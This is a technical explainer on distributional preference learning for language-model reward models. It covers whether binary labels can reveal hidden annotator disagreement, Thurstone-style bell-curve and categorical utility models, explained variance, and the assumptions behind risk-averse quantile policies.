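The aggregate direction $\mu$ measures which way the population leans. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ measures how much stable types differ from one another, excluding inconsistency within any one annotator. The non-binary mass $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be "neither". Because people who would answer "neither" split evenly when forced to choose, the share of labels favouring $a$ is $(1+\mu)/2$, which does not depend on $\tau$ or $\alpha$.

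The labels therefore identify $\mu$ and leave the other two quantities anywhere in the region

$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

$\alpha$ has an upper limit because people without an answer contribute nothing to the lean, so everyone else must produce all of it. For a given $\alpha$, disagreement is greatest when each annotator always gives the same answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that each point in the region corresponds to a possible population, so further analysis of the labels cannot narrow the region. It shrinks to a single point only when the labels are unanimous.

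In the college example, 20% of labels favour mentioning the grant, so $\mu=0.2-0.8=-0.6$. The non-binary mass can be as high as 0.4. At that limit, 60% of students don't want the information and 40% have no opinion, half of whom tick the box for the grant by chance. Nobody in this population wants to hear about the grant, yet the labels are the same as those of the original population, in which a fifth of students need it badly.

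The region is largest when the labels split evenly, and its three corners are very different worlds:

| World | Persistent disagreement $\tau$ | Non-binary mass $\alpha$ | Suitable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and leans a different way each time | 0 | 0 | Average out the noise |
| Two equal camps are firmly opposed | 1 | 0 | Serve the camps differently |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 0 | 1 | Ask for more information or abstain |

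If everyone is unsure, the labels are noisy readings of one shared opinion, and pooling them is the right way to estimate it. If there are two camps, the pooled estimate rates the responses equally, although each is clearly wrong for half the population. The developer should then find out which camp the system is serving and respond accordingly. If nobody has a preference, the labels exist only because the form required a choice, and a policy trained on them would learn from random answers. A developer who mistakes two camps for noise may impose a bad response on half the users. One who mistakes noise for two camps makes the policy cautious, or personalises it, because of a difference that doesn't exist.

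No test on binary labels can tell these worlds apart. Suppose a test returns "two camps" with probability $q$ on data from an evenly split pair. The data have the same distribution whether there are two camps or everyone is unsure, so $q$ is the same in both worlds. The test is wrong with probability $1-q$ if there are camps and $q$ if there are not, and at least one of these is 50% or more, so no test can guarantee a lower error rate than a coin toss. Saravanan and colleagues prove the same limit for choosing between actions when no action suits both worlds. By the same reasoning, a rule that must choose among all three actions is wrong at least two-thirds of the time in some world.

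Adding other pairs to the dataset does not help, because anonymous labels don't show which choices came from the same person. Even if there are two camps, and the people who prefer one cautious answer also prefer another, the labels don't reveal that pattern. Saravanan and colleagues show that, for any finite set of pairs, a single population can realise any combination of feasible values, one per pair.

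Assuming that people without a preference choose evenly overstates how informative binary labels are. Suppose 30% of people prefer the longer of two responses, 30% prefer the shorter, and the other 40% have no preference but choose the longer one 70% of the time. The longer response then gets 58% of labels, even though equal numbers of people prefer each response. A developer who didn't know about this habit could not even recover $\mu$.

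Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on data simulated from the constructions in their proofs. They set up cases that called for each of the three actions, all with the same values of $\mu$. A rule that used only 512 anonymous labels per pair did about as well as guessing. Recovering all three actions reliably required repeated questions and an option to abstain. The simulation confirms the mathematics but does not show how often each kind of case occurs in real datasets.

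Knowing $\tau$ and $\alpha$ is not enough to determine what a cautious policy should do. Persistent disagreement may come from opposed values or from two lasting ways of reading the instructions. The non-binary mass includes both people who find the responses equally good and people who refuse to choose, perhaps because both responses are dangerous. In addition, $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ describe what people choose, but not how much they stand to gain or lose. If the contexts in the optimistic and pessimistic populations are stable types of annotator, both populations have $\mu=0$, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0$, yet a cautious policy should rank the responses in opposite orders for the two populations.

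### What an inference method has to add

These theorems make no further assumptions about the data, and adding one can change the result. For example, if the noise is independent and identically distributed, standard training can recover the order of expected utilities. Shirali and colleagues suggest that additional assumptions might also make it possible to identify annotator types from anonymous data.

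An assumption rules out some of the populations that fit the labels, possibly including the true one. Suppose a developer assumes that $a$ is worth 0 to everyone and that the utility of $b$ follows a bell curve across contexts. A bell curve is symmetric, so a 50:50 split in the labels implies that $b$ also has an expected utility of 0. The developer would reach this conclusion in both the optimistic and the pessimistic population, where the correct values are +1 and −1 respectively.

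Labels can rule out an assumption that predicts the wrong shares, such as a single set of Bradley-Terry scores in the earlier three-response example. Assumptions that predict the same shares fit the labels equally well. In the example where one response wins two-thirds of its comparisons, a model with one shared utility function and a model with two types both fit perfectly, but the first gives a spread of zero and the second a spread of almost 2. DPL's choice among such explanations depends partly on the shape of the distribution it fits, so it can give a definite spread that the labels alone do not determine.

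## Estimating a distribution of utilities for each response

DPL needs only the labels a developer already has. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions. For each response, the mean-and-variance model outputs a bell curve over possible utilities, and the categorical model outputs probabilities for a fixed list of utility values.

Training works the same way in both. For each labelled pair, the network reads the prompt with each response separately and produces two distributions. A formula then gives the probability that a utility drawn from one distribution exceeds a utility drawn independently from the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the observed label, and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

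### A bell curve for each response

The mean-and-variance model gives response $a$ a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(a)$, which is its estimated spread. The difference between two independent bell-curve variables is also a bell-curve variable. Its mean is the difference of the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, the predicted probability that $a$ wins is

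$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right),\qquad m=\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b),\qquad s^2=\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2,$$

and the loss on a label that prefers $a$ to $b$ is $-\log P(a\succ b)$.

This formula for the win probability is much older than language models. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the same expression as Thurstone's 1927 model of comparative judgement. DPL adds a neural network that estimates the mean and spread from the text.

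Suppose the utility of $a$ has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1.0, and that of $b$ has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3. The means differ by 0.4, and the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{1.09}\approx 1.04$, so the model predicts that $a$ wins with probability $\Phi(0.38)\approx 0.65$. The loss is $-\ln 0.65\approx 0.43$ for a label that favours $a$ and about 1.05 for one that favours $b$.

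Halving the spread of $a$ to 0.5 raises the predicted probability to 0.75, so the loss falls to 0.28 on labels that favour $a$ but rises to 1.40 on labels that favour $b$. A label that agrees with the order of the means therefore pushes both spreads down, and one that contradicts it pushes both up. If 65% of labels favour $a$, the average loss is 0.648 with the original spread and 0.675 with the halved one, so training keeps the wider spread.

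This pair alone can't show which response has the large spread, because swapping the two spreads gives the same prediction of 0.65. Doubling all four numbers also leaves the prediction unchanged. Only comparisons with other responses can separate the spread of $a$ from that of $b$.

### Probabilities for a fixed list of values

A bell curve has a single peak, so it fits some kinds of disagreement badly. In the college example, mentioning the Pell Grant is worth −1 to most students and 20 to the rest. No student's value lies between −1 and 20, but a bell curve with the correct mean of 3.2 and standard deviation of 8.4 puts two-thirds of its probability there.

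The categorical model can represent two peaks. The developer chooses $n$ evenly spaced utilities $u_1<\dots<u_n$, and the network outputs a probability $\hat p(u_i\mid a)$ for each. The predicted probability that $a$ wins is now a double sum:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat p(u_i\mid a)\left[\tfrac12\,\hat p(u_i\mid b)+\sum_{j<i}\hat p(u_j\mid b)\right].$$

The probability $P(a\succ b)$ is the total probability of all combinations in which the utility of $a$ is higher, plus half the probability of ties. The loss on a label that prefers $a$ is again $-\log P(a\succ b)$.

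Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this model trained more stably with an entropy bonus, which subtracts $\kappa$ times the average entropy of the output distributions from the loss. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one value and highest when it is spread evenly. The bonus can affect the estimated spread, although they call it small and set $\kappa$ to 0.1. With ten categories, an even distribution lowers the loss by $0.1\times\ln 10\approx 0.23$, a third of the loss from guessing a label at random (0.69). If the labels provide little evidence about a response, the bonus pulls its distribution towards an even one, and the developer sees a large spread.

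### How win rates show spread

A response's spread can be estimated from how its win rate changes with the strength of its opponent. For example, three opponents might have mean utilities of −1, 0 and 1, each with a spread of 0.5. Under the mean-and-variance model, a response with mean 0 and spread 0.5 beats them 92%, 50% and 8% of the time. If its spread is 3, it beats them 63%, 50% and 37% of the time. The wider spread makes the response lose more often to the weak opponent and win more often against the strong one, because its utility varies more.

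A four-response example shows how hidden context can cause this. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request. Response J gives full instructions, N gives harmless background, B is a botched version of N, and S politely refuses. Half the labels come from a context that rewards help, where the ranking from best to worst is J, N, B, S. The other half come from a context that rewards caution, where the ranking is S, N, B, J. N beats B in both contexts, while J and S each win half their comparisons with every other response.

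A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it can only fit the preferences approximately. The best fit gives J and S a score of 0, N a score of 0.53 and B a score of −0.53. The table compares its predictions with those of two DPL models. In the mean-and-variance model, N and B have means of 0.5 and −0.5 and spreads of 0.2, while J and S have means of 0 and spreads of 10. In the categorical model, N always has utility 5/9 and B always has utility 4/9, while J and S each have utility 0 or 1 with equal probability.

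| Comparison | Labels | Bradley-Terry | Mean-and-variance | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N beats B | 100% | 74% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| N beats J or S | 50% | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| J or S beats B | 50% | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| J beats S | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Any mean-and-variance model that fits these labels well must give J and S large spreads. Because N always beats B, N must have the higher mean, and the spreads of N and B must be small relative to the gap between their means. J's mean is at least half that gap away from one of the two means. If J's spread were also small, J would nearly always win or nearly always lose against that response. The prediction can approach 50% only if J's spread is large compared with the gap, and the same is true of S.

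The labels do not determine how large the spreads of J and S are. In the mean-and-variance model, the fit keeps improving as these spreads grow, so their final values depend on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights. In the categorical model, J and S need only have half their probability above N and half below B. Utilities of 3/9 and 6/9 therefore fit exactly as well as 0 and 1, although the spread is 0.17 instead of 0.50. The labels also do not determine the cause of the spread, since the win rates would be the same if labellers tossed a coin whenever they saw J or S.

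In practice, preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, so J may face N but never B or S. The network has to pool evidence across prompts, for example by learning that detailed answers to dangerous requests win about half the time, whether the alternative is good or bad. The spread it estimates therefore describes a kind of response that it recognises from the text. If it groups responses badly, it may not estimate a wider spread for the contested ones.

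### The choices in the original study

Siththaranjan and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. They gave it a new final layer with one, two or ten outputs, depending on the reward model.

| Step | Standard reward model | Mean-and-variance DPL | Categorical DPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per response | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Conversion | The output is the score | The first output is the mean; $\log(1+e^{x})$ of the second is the spread | A softmax gives probabilities for ten utilities from 0 to 1 |
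| Loss | Bradley-Terry | The bell-curve formula | The double sum, minus the entropy bonus |

The function $\log(1+e^{x})$, called softplus, keeps the spread positive. A softmax exponentiates the outputs and divides by their total, so that they form probabilities.

The other settings were the same for all three. The researchers trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to them. Each training step used two comparisons, and the learning rate fell from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-7}$. They made one pass through the full dataset, or two passes when training on only its helpfulness or harmlessness subset, so that every model received roughly the same number of updates. A mild weight decay of 0.0001 discouraged large weights.

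The number of categories limits how finely the categorical model can separate responses. With ten values, it can rank at most ten responses so that each always beats the next. Any further response has to share a value with another, which the model treats as a tie, or spread its probability over several values. Ten is probably enough for a single prompt with a handful of candidate responses. More categories would describe the distribution in more detail, but the labels would leave more of that detail undetermined.

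### Explained variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset with a measure borrowed from regression. Let $\hat\mu(a)$ and $\hat\sigma(a)^2$ be the mean and variance of the distribution that DPL outputs for $a$. The explained variance is

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\hat\sigma(a)^2]},$$

where $a$ ranges evenly over the responses. The numerator measures how much the average utility differs between responses. The extra term in the denominator measures how much a typical response's utility varies across contexts. A value near 1 means that the text of a response almost determines its utility, and $1-r^2$ is the share of the variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

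With the true utilities in the college example, the two responses have mean utilities of 3.2 and 0, so the variance of the means is 2.56. The utility of mentioning the grant has a variance of 70.56 across students, and the utility of leaving it out has none, so the average variance is 35.28. This gives $r^2=2.56/37.84\approx 0.07$, so 93% of the variation depends on who the student is.

An estimated $r^2$ is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute figure. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained both versions on the same helpfulness labels, the mean-and-variance model gave an $r^2$ of 0.89 and the categorical one gave 0.63. The entropy bonus may explain part of the difference, because it widens the categorical distributions. Equally good fits of the same model can also give different values of $r^2$. In the four-response example, the categorical fit that puts J and S at 0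 or 1 gives 0.01, while the fit that puts them at 3/9 or 6/9 gives 0.10.

A further problem is that the labels do not determine the level or scale of the utilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that the mean-and-variance model makes the same predictions if one adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and every spread by the same positive number. Neither change affects $r^2$. But labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant and the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt without changing any prediction. Adding 5 to every mean for one prompt could then raise the variance of the means, and with it $r^2$, even though the labels are the same. The network shares its weights across prompts, which limits this freedom but does not remove it. A developer can avoid the problem without new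 labels by generating several responses to each prompt and computing $r^2$ for each prompt separately.

For a single response, a large spread suggests that hidden context matters a lot, but spreads are most safely compared among responses to the same prompt, which share a scale. In his talk, Hadfield-Menell described detecting hidden context as the main use of DPL. On this view, a large spread is a reason to inspect the data and try to give the reward model more of the missing context. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise recommend reading the responses with large spreads before deploying a system. Reading them can also reveal careless labelling, which no summary statistic would show.

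### A test with known utilities

The researchers also tested DPL on the artificial data they had used to check the Borda theorem, where response $a$ has utility $a$ if $a < 0.8$ and either $2a$ or 0 otherwise. The true spread is therefore zero for responses below 0.8 and $a$ for the rest. Applying the definition of $r^2$ to these utilities gives 0.34, so the spread in the top fifth of responses accounts for about two-thirds of the total variance.

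The win rates follow the pattern of the four-response example. Response 0.5 beats every lower-numbered response and loses to every response between 0.5 and 0.8. Response 0.9 wins half its comparisons with each response below 0.8. DPL correctly gave high-variance distributions to the responses above 0.8.

DPL can detect the spread in a response's utility and still estimate its mean wrongly. Response 0.8 has a higher expected utility than any response below it, but it wins only half its comparisons with those responses and a quarter with responses above it. The mean-and-variance model predicts a win rate above 50% only for the response with the higher mean, so the best fit should place response 0.8 near the middle of the range. A developer who used only DPL's means could therefore underrate responses whose utility has a high average and a large spread.

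The test was also easier than learning from real data. Its responses lay on a line, neighbouring responses had similar utilities except at 0.8, and each response could be compared with others of any utility. A language model has to infer from text which responses are similar, usually with only one comparison for each prompt.

### Later distributional reward models

Researchers have since proposed other ways to turn two distributions into a predicted label. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, which trains on ordinary single labels, also gives each response a bell curve. After drawing two utilities, however, it applies the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always choosing the higher one:

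$$P(a\succ b)=\int \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(t\,;\,\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b),\;\hat\sigma(a)^2+\hat\sigma(b)^2\right)dt.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(t;m,v)$ is the normal density with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The integral has no simple formula, so the researchers approximate it by sampling. With the means and spreads from the earlier example, this model predicts a win probability of about 0.58 instead of 0.65, because the logistic formula adds noise. If every spread is zero, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry. The spreads therefore represent only the inconsistency that this logistic noise doesn't explain, and the fixed size of the noise sets the scale of the utilities.

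The extra output did not make the model worse at picking the preferred response. On RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with known preferences, it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a standard reward model and 84.8% for an average of five standard models.

But *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* measures a response's uncertainty by the average overlap between its distribution and those of many other responses, rather than by its spread. The overlap of densities $p$ and $q$ is $\int\sqrt{p(t)q(t)}\,dt$. The reasoning is that a given spread matters less when the means are far apart. This measure behaved as it should in the label-reversal test, rising as the researchers reversed more labels, up to half of them, and falling beyond that point as the reversed preference became the consistent one.

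Overlap is poorly suited to finding hidden context, though. Two ordinary responses with the same mean and the same tiny spread overlap completely and score 1, even if nobody disagrees about either. In the mean-and-variance fit to the four-response example, J and N overlap by only 0.20 because J's curve is much wider. In a dataset full of uncontroversial responses of similar quality, the contested response could therefore receive the lowest uncertainty. Reversing labels at random across a dataset would not expose this weakness, because it makes the labels for all responses less consistent at once.

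*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) is closer to categorical DPL. It uses the probabilities that the language model already gives to a set of ratings, instead of adding an output layer. Its loss is the same double sum but without half credit for ties. The gradient pushes the preferred response's probability towards the top rating and the rejected one's towards the bottom. If a response wins some comparisons and loses others, its probability is pushed towards both ends, which can produce the two peaks expected from a divided population.

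Dropping the half credit for ties makes the spread harder to interpret. Suppose two responses are equally good and labellers split evenly between them. DPL can give both the same utility with certainty and correctly predict 50%. If the ordinal model gave both the same rating with certainty, it would predict a zero chance of a win for either, and the loss would be infinite. Spreading both responses evenly over ten ratings raises the prediction to 45% for each. Training therefore rewards spread even where every annotator would rate the two responses the same. On four benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version of the ordinal model averaged 74.2%, compared with 69.9% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The two started from different language models, and these benchmarks measure how often a model picks the better response, not whether its spread is accurate.

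The energy-based model doesn't fix the distribution's shape. A network takes a response and a candidate reward and outputs a number whose exponential is proportional to the probability of that reward. This can represent almost any distribution, but preference labels that don't determine the width of a two-peaked distribution will leave even more undetermined when the shape is also free.

Two groups have compared the mean-and-variance approach with alternatives on datasets where several people judged each pair. Zhang and colleagues trained a DPL-style model on all the individual labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and it picked the preferred response 53% and 57% of the time. They also measured how well it separated pairs with diverging preferences from the rest, and it scored 0.55 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own mean-and-variance model, which uses a different loss,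 reached 66% and 68% on preferences and 0.62 and 0.58 on disagreement. The DPL-style model's 53% accuracy on MultiPref suggests that it had barely learned the preferences, so training difficulties may explain why it detected disagreement poorly. In the original study, the same kind of model predicted helpfulness labels about as well as a standard one.

Fang and colleagues trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, which is more informative than single labels. Their mean-and-variance model still performed much like Bradley-Terry. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 73.2% on RewardBench after training on MultiPref, against 71.7% for Bradley-Terry. After training on a related dataset, HelpSteer3, it scored 78.7%, against 79.4% for Bradley-Terry. The estimated means and spreads were also strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the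 mean.

They attribute the correlation to the freedom to shift and rescale the utilities, and found that it weakened when they added coarse quality labels for individual responses. But shifting all the means, or rescaling all the means and spreads together, doesn't change a correlation. A scale that varies by prompt is a more plausible explanation, because a larger scale increases the spreads for a prompt and moves its means further from zero. Khorasani and colleagues note the same freedom in a model that gives each prompt its own noise level. Their model would not help to choose a cautious response, since every response to a prompt has the same noise. DPL allows the spread to differ between responses to the same prompt, so testing whether it has learned those differences would require comparing responses within prompts.

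## The assumptions that give an estimated spread its meaning

A DPL model outputs a spread for every response, even when the labels do not determine one. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned distributions match the true ones. The answer depends on assumptions about utilities, labellers and the network, and a developer with anonymous binary labels can check only some of them.

### Independence between responses

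A labeller judges both responses in a comparison in the same context, but the DPL loss treats their utilities as separate draws. If two utilities follow bell curves and have correlation $\rho$ across contexts, the correct win probability is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $m$ is again the difference between the two means and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in utilities:

$$s^2=\sigma(a)^2-2\rho\,\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)+\sigma(b)^2.$$

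DPL's mean-and-variance model sets the correlation $\rho$ to zero. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone included the correlation but explained that he had to simplify it, because if each pair has its own correlation, every new win rate adds a new unknown and the problem can't be solved. Assuming independence removes all these unknowns.

Thurstone also described a case where independence fails. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both handwriting samples being compared, so the two judgements rise together. A shift that affects every response equally cancels out in each comparison and so does not affect the labels. Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all.

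A shared shift can also move the spread from one response to another. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request, and the candidate responses are a refusal, S, and two sets of instructions, J and K, with K slightly clearer than J. Half the labels come from a context that rewards help and half from one that rewards caution.

| | Utility of J | Utility of K | Utility of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, help | 10 | 11 | 0 |
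| World 1, caution | −10 | −9 | 0 |
| World 2, help | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| World 2, caution | 0 | 1 | 10 |

World 2 is World 1 with 10 subtracted from every utility in the first context and added to every utility in the second, so both worlds produce the same labels. K always beats J, and S wins half its comparisons with each. Utilities drawn separately for each response can fit these win rates only if S has a wide spread and J and K have narrow ones, as in World 2. If World 1 is true, DPL gives the widest spread to S, the refusal, even though S is the only response whose utility never changes, and a cautious policy would avoid S.

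With two refusals and one set of instructions, the same reasoning would give the instructions the wide spread, so the outnumbered response is the one that looks contested. A developer can test for this by retraining the model without some kinds of response. If the wide spread moves from instructions to refusals, it depends on the mix of candidate responses.

In the artificial test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the utilities of all responses from 0.8 upwards depended on the same context, so independence was false there too. Response 0.9 beats response 0.85 in half of contexts and ties with it in the other half, so it is preferred in 75% of labels. If the two utilities were drawn independently from their true distributions, it would be preferred in 62.5%. DPL still found the contested responses, probably because four-fifths of the responses had a fixed utility. A fixed utility is independent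 of every other utility, so the loss was correct for every comparison that involved one.

### Counting unknowns and win rates

The bell-curve assumption reduces each response's distribution to two numbers, a mean and a spread, so $N$ responses to one prompt have $2N$ unknowns. Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons determine neither the level nor the unit of utility, so the developer can set one mean to 0 and one spread to 1, which leaves $2N-2$ unknowns. Unlimited labels on every pair would supply $N(N-1)/2$ win rates.

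| Responses to one prompt | Unknowns, $2N-2$ | Win rates, $N(N-1)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 | 45 |

At least four responses are needed to have as many pairs as unknowns. Thurstone made this count in 1927 and gave the same minimum. His Case III, a model with independent judgements and unequal spreads, uses the same formula as mean-and-variance DPL. If all pairs share one unknown correlation, the extra unknown raises the minimum to five.

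Having as many win rates as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Here are two sets of bell curves for four responses:

| Response | Fit 1: mean | Fit 1: spread | Fit 1: 1% quantile | Fit 2: mean | Fit 2: spread | Fit 2: 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | −4.7 | 0 | 6 | −14.0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −5.0 | 4 | 4 | −5.3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | −5.3 | 6 | 3 | −1.0 |
| D | 8 | 6 | −6.0 | 8 | 2 | 3.3 |

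All six win rates are identical in the two fits. For example, D beats C with probability $\Phi(4/\sqrt{52})$ in Fit 1 and $\Phi(2/\sqrt{13})$ in Fit 2, and both are 71%. But ranking the responses from best to worst by their 1% quantile gives A, B, C, D under Fit 1 and D, C, B, A under Fit 2. Adding a fifth response would usually distinguish the two fits, because it adds four win rates and only two unknowns.

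Psychologists have proved identification results for Thurstone's models, but mostly for richer data. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, say that fixing one mean and one variance is enough to identify Case III. In their setting each respondent judges every pair, so four responses give fifteen correlations between choices as well as six win rates. Anonymous labels give only the win rates, and the two fits above show that these are not always enough to identify the model.

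Even the richer data cannot confirm independence. Tsai's *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment* gives a rule for when different patterns of spread and correlation fit equally well. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt applied it to a survey in which 57 Spanish psychology students ranked four career areas. In the simplest adequate model, the four preferences were independent and had equal variances, but a model with correlated preferences and variances of 1.6, 3.0, 1.6 and 3.2 fit equally well. A researcher who assumed independence would conclude that no career was more divisive than another, although the rankings are just as compatible with two careers having about twice the variance of the others.

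### When the bell curve is the wrong shape

Thurstone treated the bell curve as part of the definition of his scale when there was one observer, but as an assumption when there was a group. He thought the assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Hidden context often splits labellers in this way. For example, a dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels contains two groups with opposite views of responses that give dangerous help.

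With enough responses to the same prompt, a developer can test the assumed shape by fitting the model to some pairs and predicting the win rates of the rest. Ten responses, for example, give 45 win rates for 18 unknowns. Thurstone proposed a similar check, deriving the scale from different items to see whether it stayed the same. Large prediction errors would be evidence against the combination of bell curves and independence, but wouldn't show which of the two is wrong. Accurate predictions wouldn't confirm the shape, because a wrong shape can still predict every win rate.

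The categorical model doesn't assume a bell curve, but it has more unknowns. With ten categories, each response has nine free probabilities, so ten responses have 90, twice the number of pairwise win rates (45). More than one set of distributions can therefore fit the labels, and in the original study the entropy bonus partly determined which one the model learned.

### A safe middle choice hidden by ties

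Without the botched answer, the earlier dangerous request has three possible responses: full instructions (J), harmless background (N) and a refusal (S). Suppose half the annotators rank them J, N, S from best to worst, and the other half rank them S, N, J. N is the safe choice because nobody ranks it last, but the win rates do not show this because every pair splits 50:50, as in the earlier examples of opposed rankings.

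In the mean-and-variance model, the prediction depends on the difference in means divided by the combined spread, so when the means are equal the model predicts 50% for every pair, whatever the spreads are. N could have a spread of 0.1 and J a spread of 10, or the reverse, and the loss would be the same. Training on these pairs therefore can't correct a bad starting point, and the spreads stay wherever the network's initial weights and its training on other prompts put them.

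The categorical model gives a definite but unhelpful answer here. It predicts 50% for every pair whenever the three responses share the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, and the entropy bonus favours the most even one. All three responses therefore receive a probability of 10% on each of the ten utilities and a spread of 0.32, so N looks as contested as J.

Restoring the botched version of N gives the model a win rate far from 50% to fit, so it estimates a narrow spread for N, as in the earlier four-response example. A developer should therefore distrust a response's spread if the model predicts about 50% for every comparison that includes the response. Developers can also check a spread by training the model several times from different random weights. If the spread changes between runs while the predicted win rates stay the same, it does not come from the labels.

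### Borrowing evidence from similar responses

The counts above are for the case where people compare every pair of responses to a prompt many times. Survey researchers sometimes have such data. Cattelan describes a study in which 303 Viennese students compared six universities, and each of the fifteen pairs received at least 212 answers. In preference datasets, most prompts have only one pair of responses, often with one label. Khorasani and colleagues point out that a single comparison between two responses is not enough to identify even one noise level for the prompt.

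DPL relies on the network to generalise between comparisons. It assumes that responses the network represents as similar also have similar utilities and spreads. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary reward model also has to generalise between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is.

This assumption fails when the network can't detect a difference that matters. Suppose half the proofs in a dataset are correct and half contain a subtle error that every annotator spots but the network can't detect. The network treats all the proofs as one kind of response, which sometimes beats strong alternatives and sometimes loses to weak ones. It will therefore estimate a wide spread for all of them, even though the annotators agree about each one. Estimating too narrow a spread is more dangerous. If a few harmful answers resemble many uncontroversial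 ones, the network may give them the narrow spread of the majority.

Khorasani and colleagues found a related problem with the noise level they fitted to each prompt. They proved that two prompts with the same average response length and the same strength of preference can receive different noise levels only because response lengths vary more for one of them. They also warned that the fitted noise may reflect errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it.

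A developer can look for this failure by training DPL on a more capable language model. The wide spread on the proofs should shrink once the network can detect the errors, while a spread due to opposed values should remain. The developer can also check whether spread rises with response length. A strong relationship doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong, since people do disagree about length, but it is a reason to compare responses of similar length before trusting the estimate.

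### Slips look like opposed values

Thurstone introduced the spread to describe how one observer judges the same item differently on different occasions. DPL uses the same formula for differences between people. Its spread therefore combines one person's inconsistency with disagreement between people, which a cautious policy should treat differently, as earlier sections explained. The formula also has no separate term for mistakes.

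*RewardUQ* (2026) follows the Bradley-Terry convention, which puts the randomness in people's choices rather than in the reward. Under that convention, a reward model has no irreducible spread to estimate, only uncertainty from limited knowledge. Switching to the mean-and-variance model changes what a 65% win rate means, even though the data stay the same.

Simple misclicks can produce a large and misleading spread. Suppose everyone ranks three responses C, B, A from best to worst, but one label in ten is reversed by accident. The better response then wins 90% of labels in every pair. Bell curves with independent draws have difficulty with this pattern, because C should beat A more often than it beats B. The model can come close by giving one response a much wider spread than the others:

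| Response | Mean | Spread | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | −0.23 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| C | 1.47 | 1 | −0.86 |

These values predict win rates of 90% for B over A, 90% for C over B and 93% for C over A. Shrinking every spread except C's towards zero makes the fit as good as one likes. A policy that maximises the 1% quantile would then put C last, though all the annotators think it is the best response. An equally good fit gives the wide spread to A instead, and the same policy would then put C first.

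Win rates that level off below 100%, however unequal the responses are, suggest a constant rate of slips. If only certain responses have win rates stuck near 50%, opposed values are a more likely cause. Neither sign is conclusive, because a tenth of annotators sincerely preferring the reverse order would produce the same 90% pattern as the misclicks. Saravanan and colleagues show that slips can be distinguished from sincere preferences only when the same person answers the same question twice, because a slip usually disappears on the second attempt and a settled preference does not.

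### The worst 1% is mostly extrapolation

Siththaranjan and colleagues make their reward models cautious by using the 1% quantile of each response's distribution. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 times the spread. Assuming that the tails follow this curve lets a developer estimate what happens in rare contexts from labels that mostly come from common ones.

Suppose a response is worth 1 to 99% of people and −100 to the other 1%, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The response wins 99% of labels. Any bell curve that puts 99% of its probability above 0 has a 1% quantile of exactly 0, so a fitted model that uses this quantile as the response's bad case rates it no worse than the alternative. The labels show how many people are worse off but not by how much, so the estimated size of their loss depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and a bell curve makes it small.

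The curve can also exaggerate a response's risk. In the mean-and-variance fit to the four-response example, J has a mean of 0 and a spread of 10, so its 1% quantile is −23. A spread of 100 fits the same labels slightly better and gives a 1% quantile of −233. How cautious the policy is about J then depends on when training stopped.

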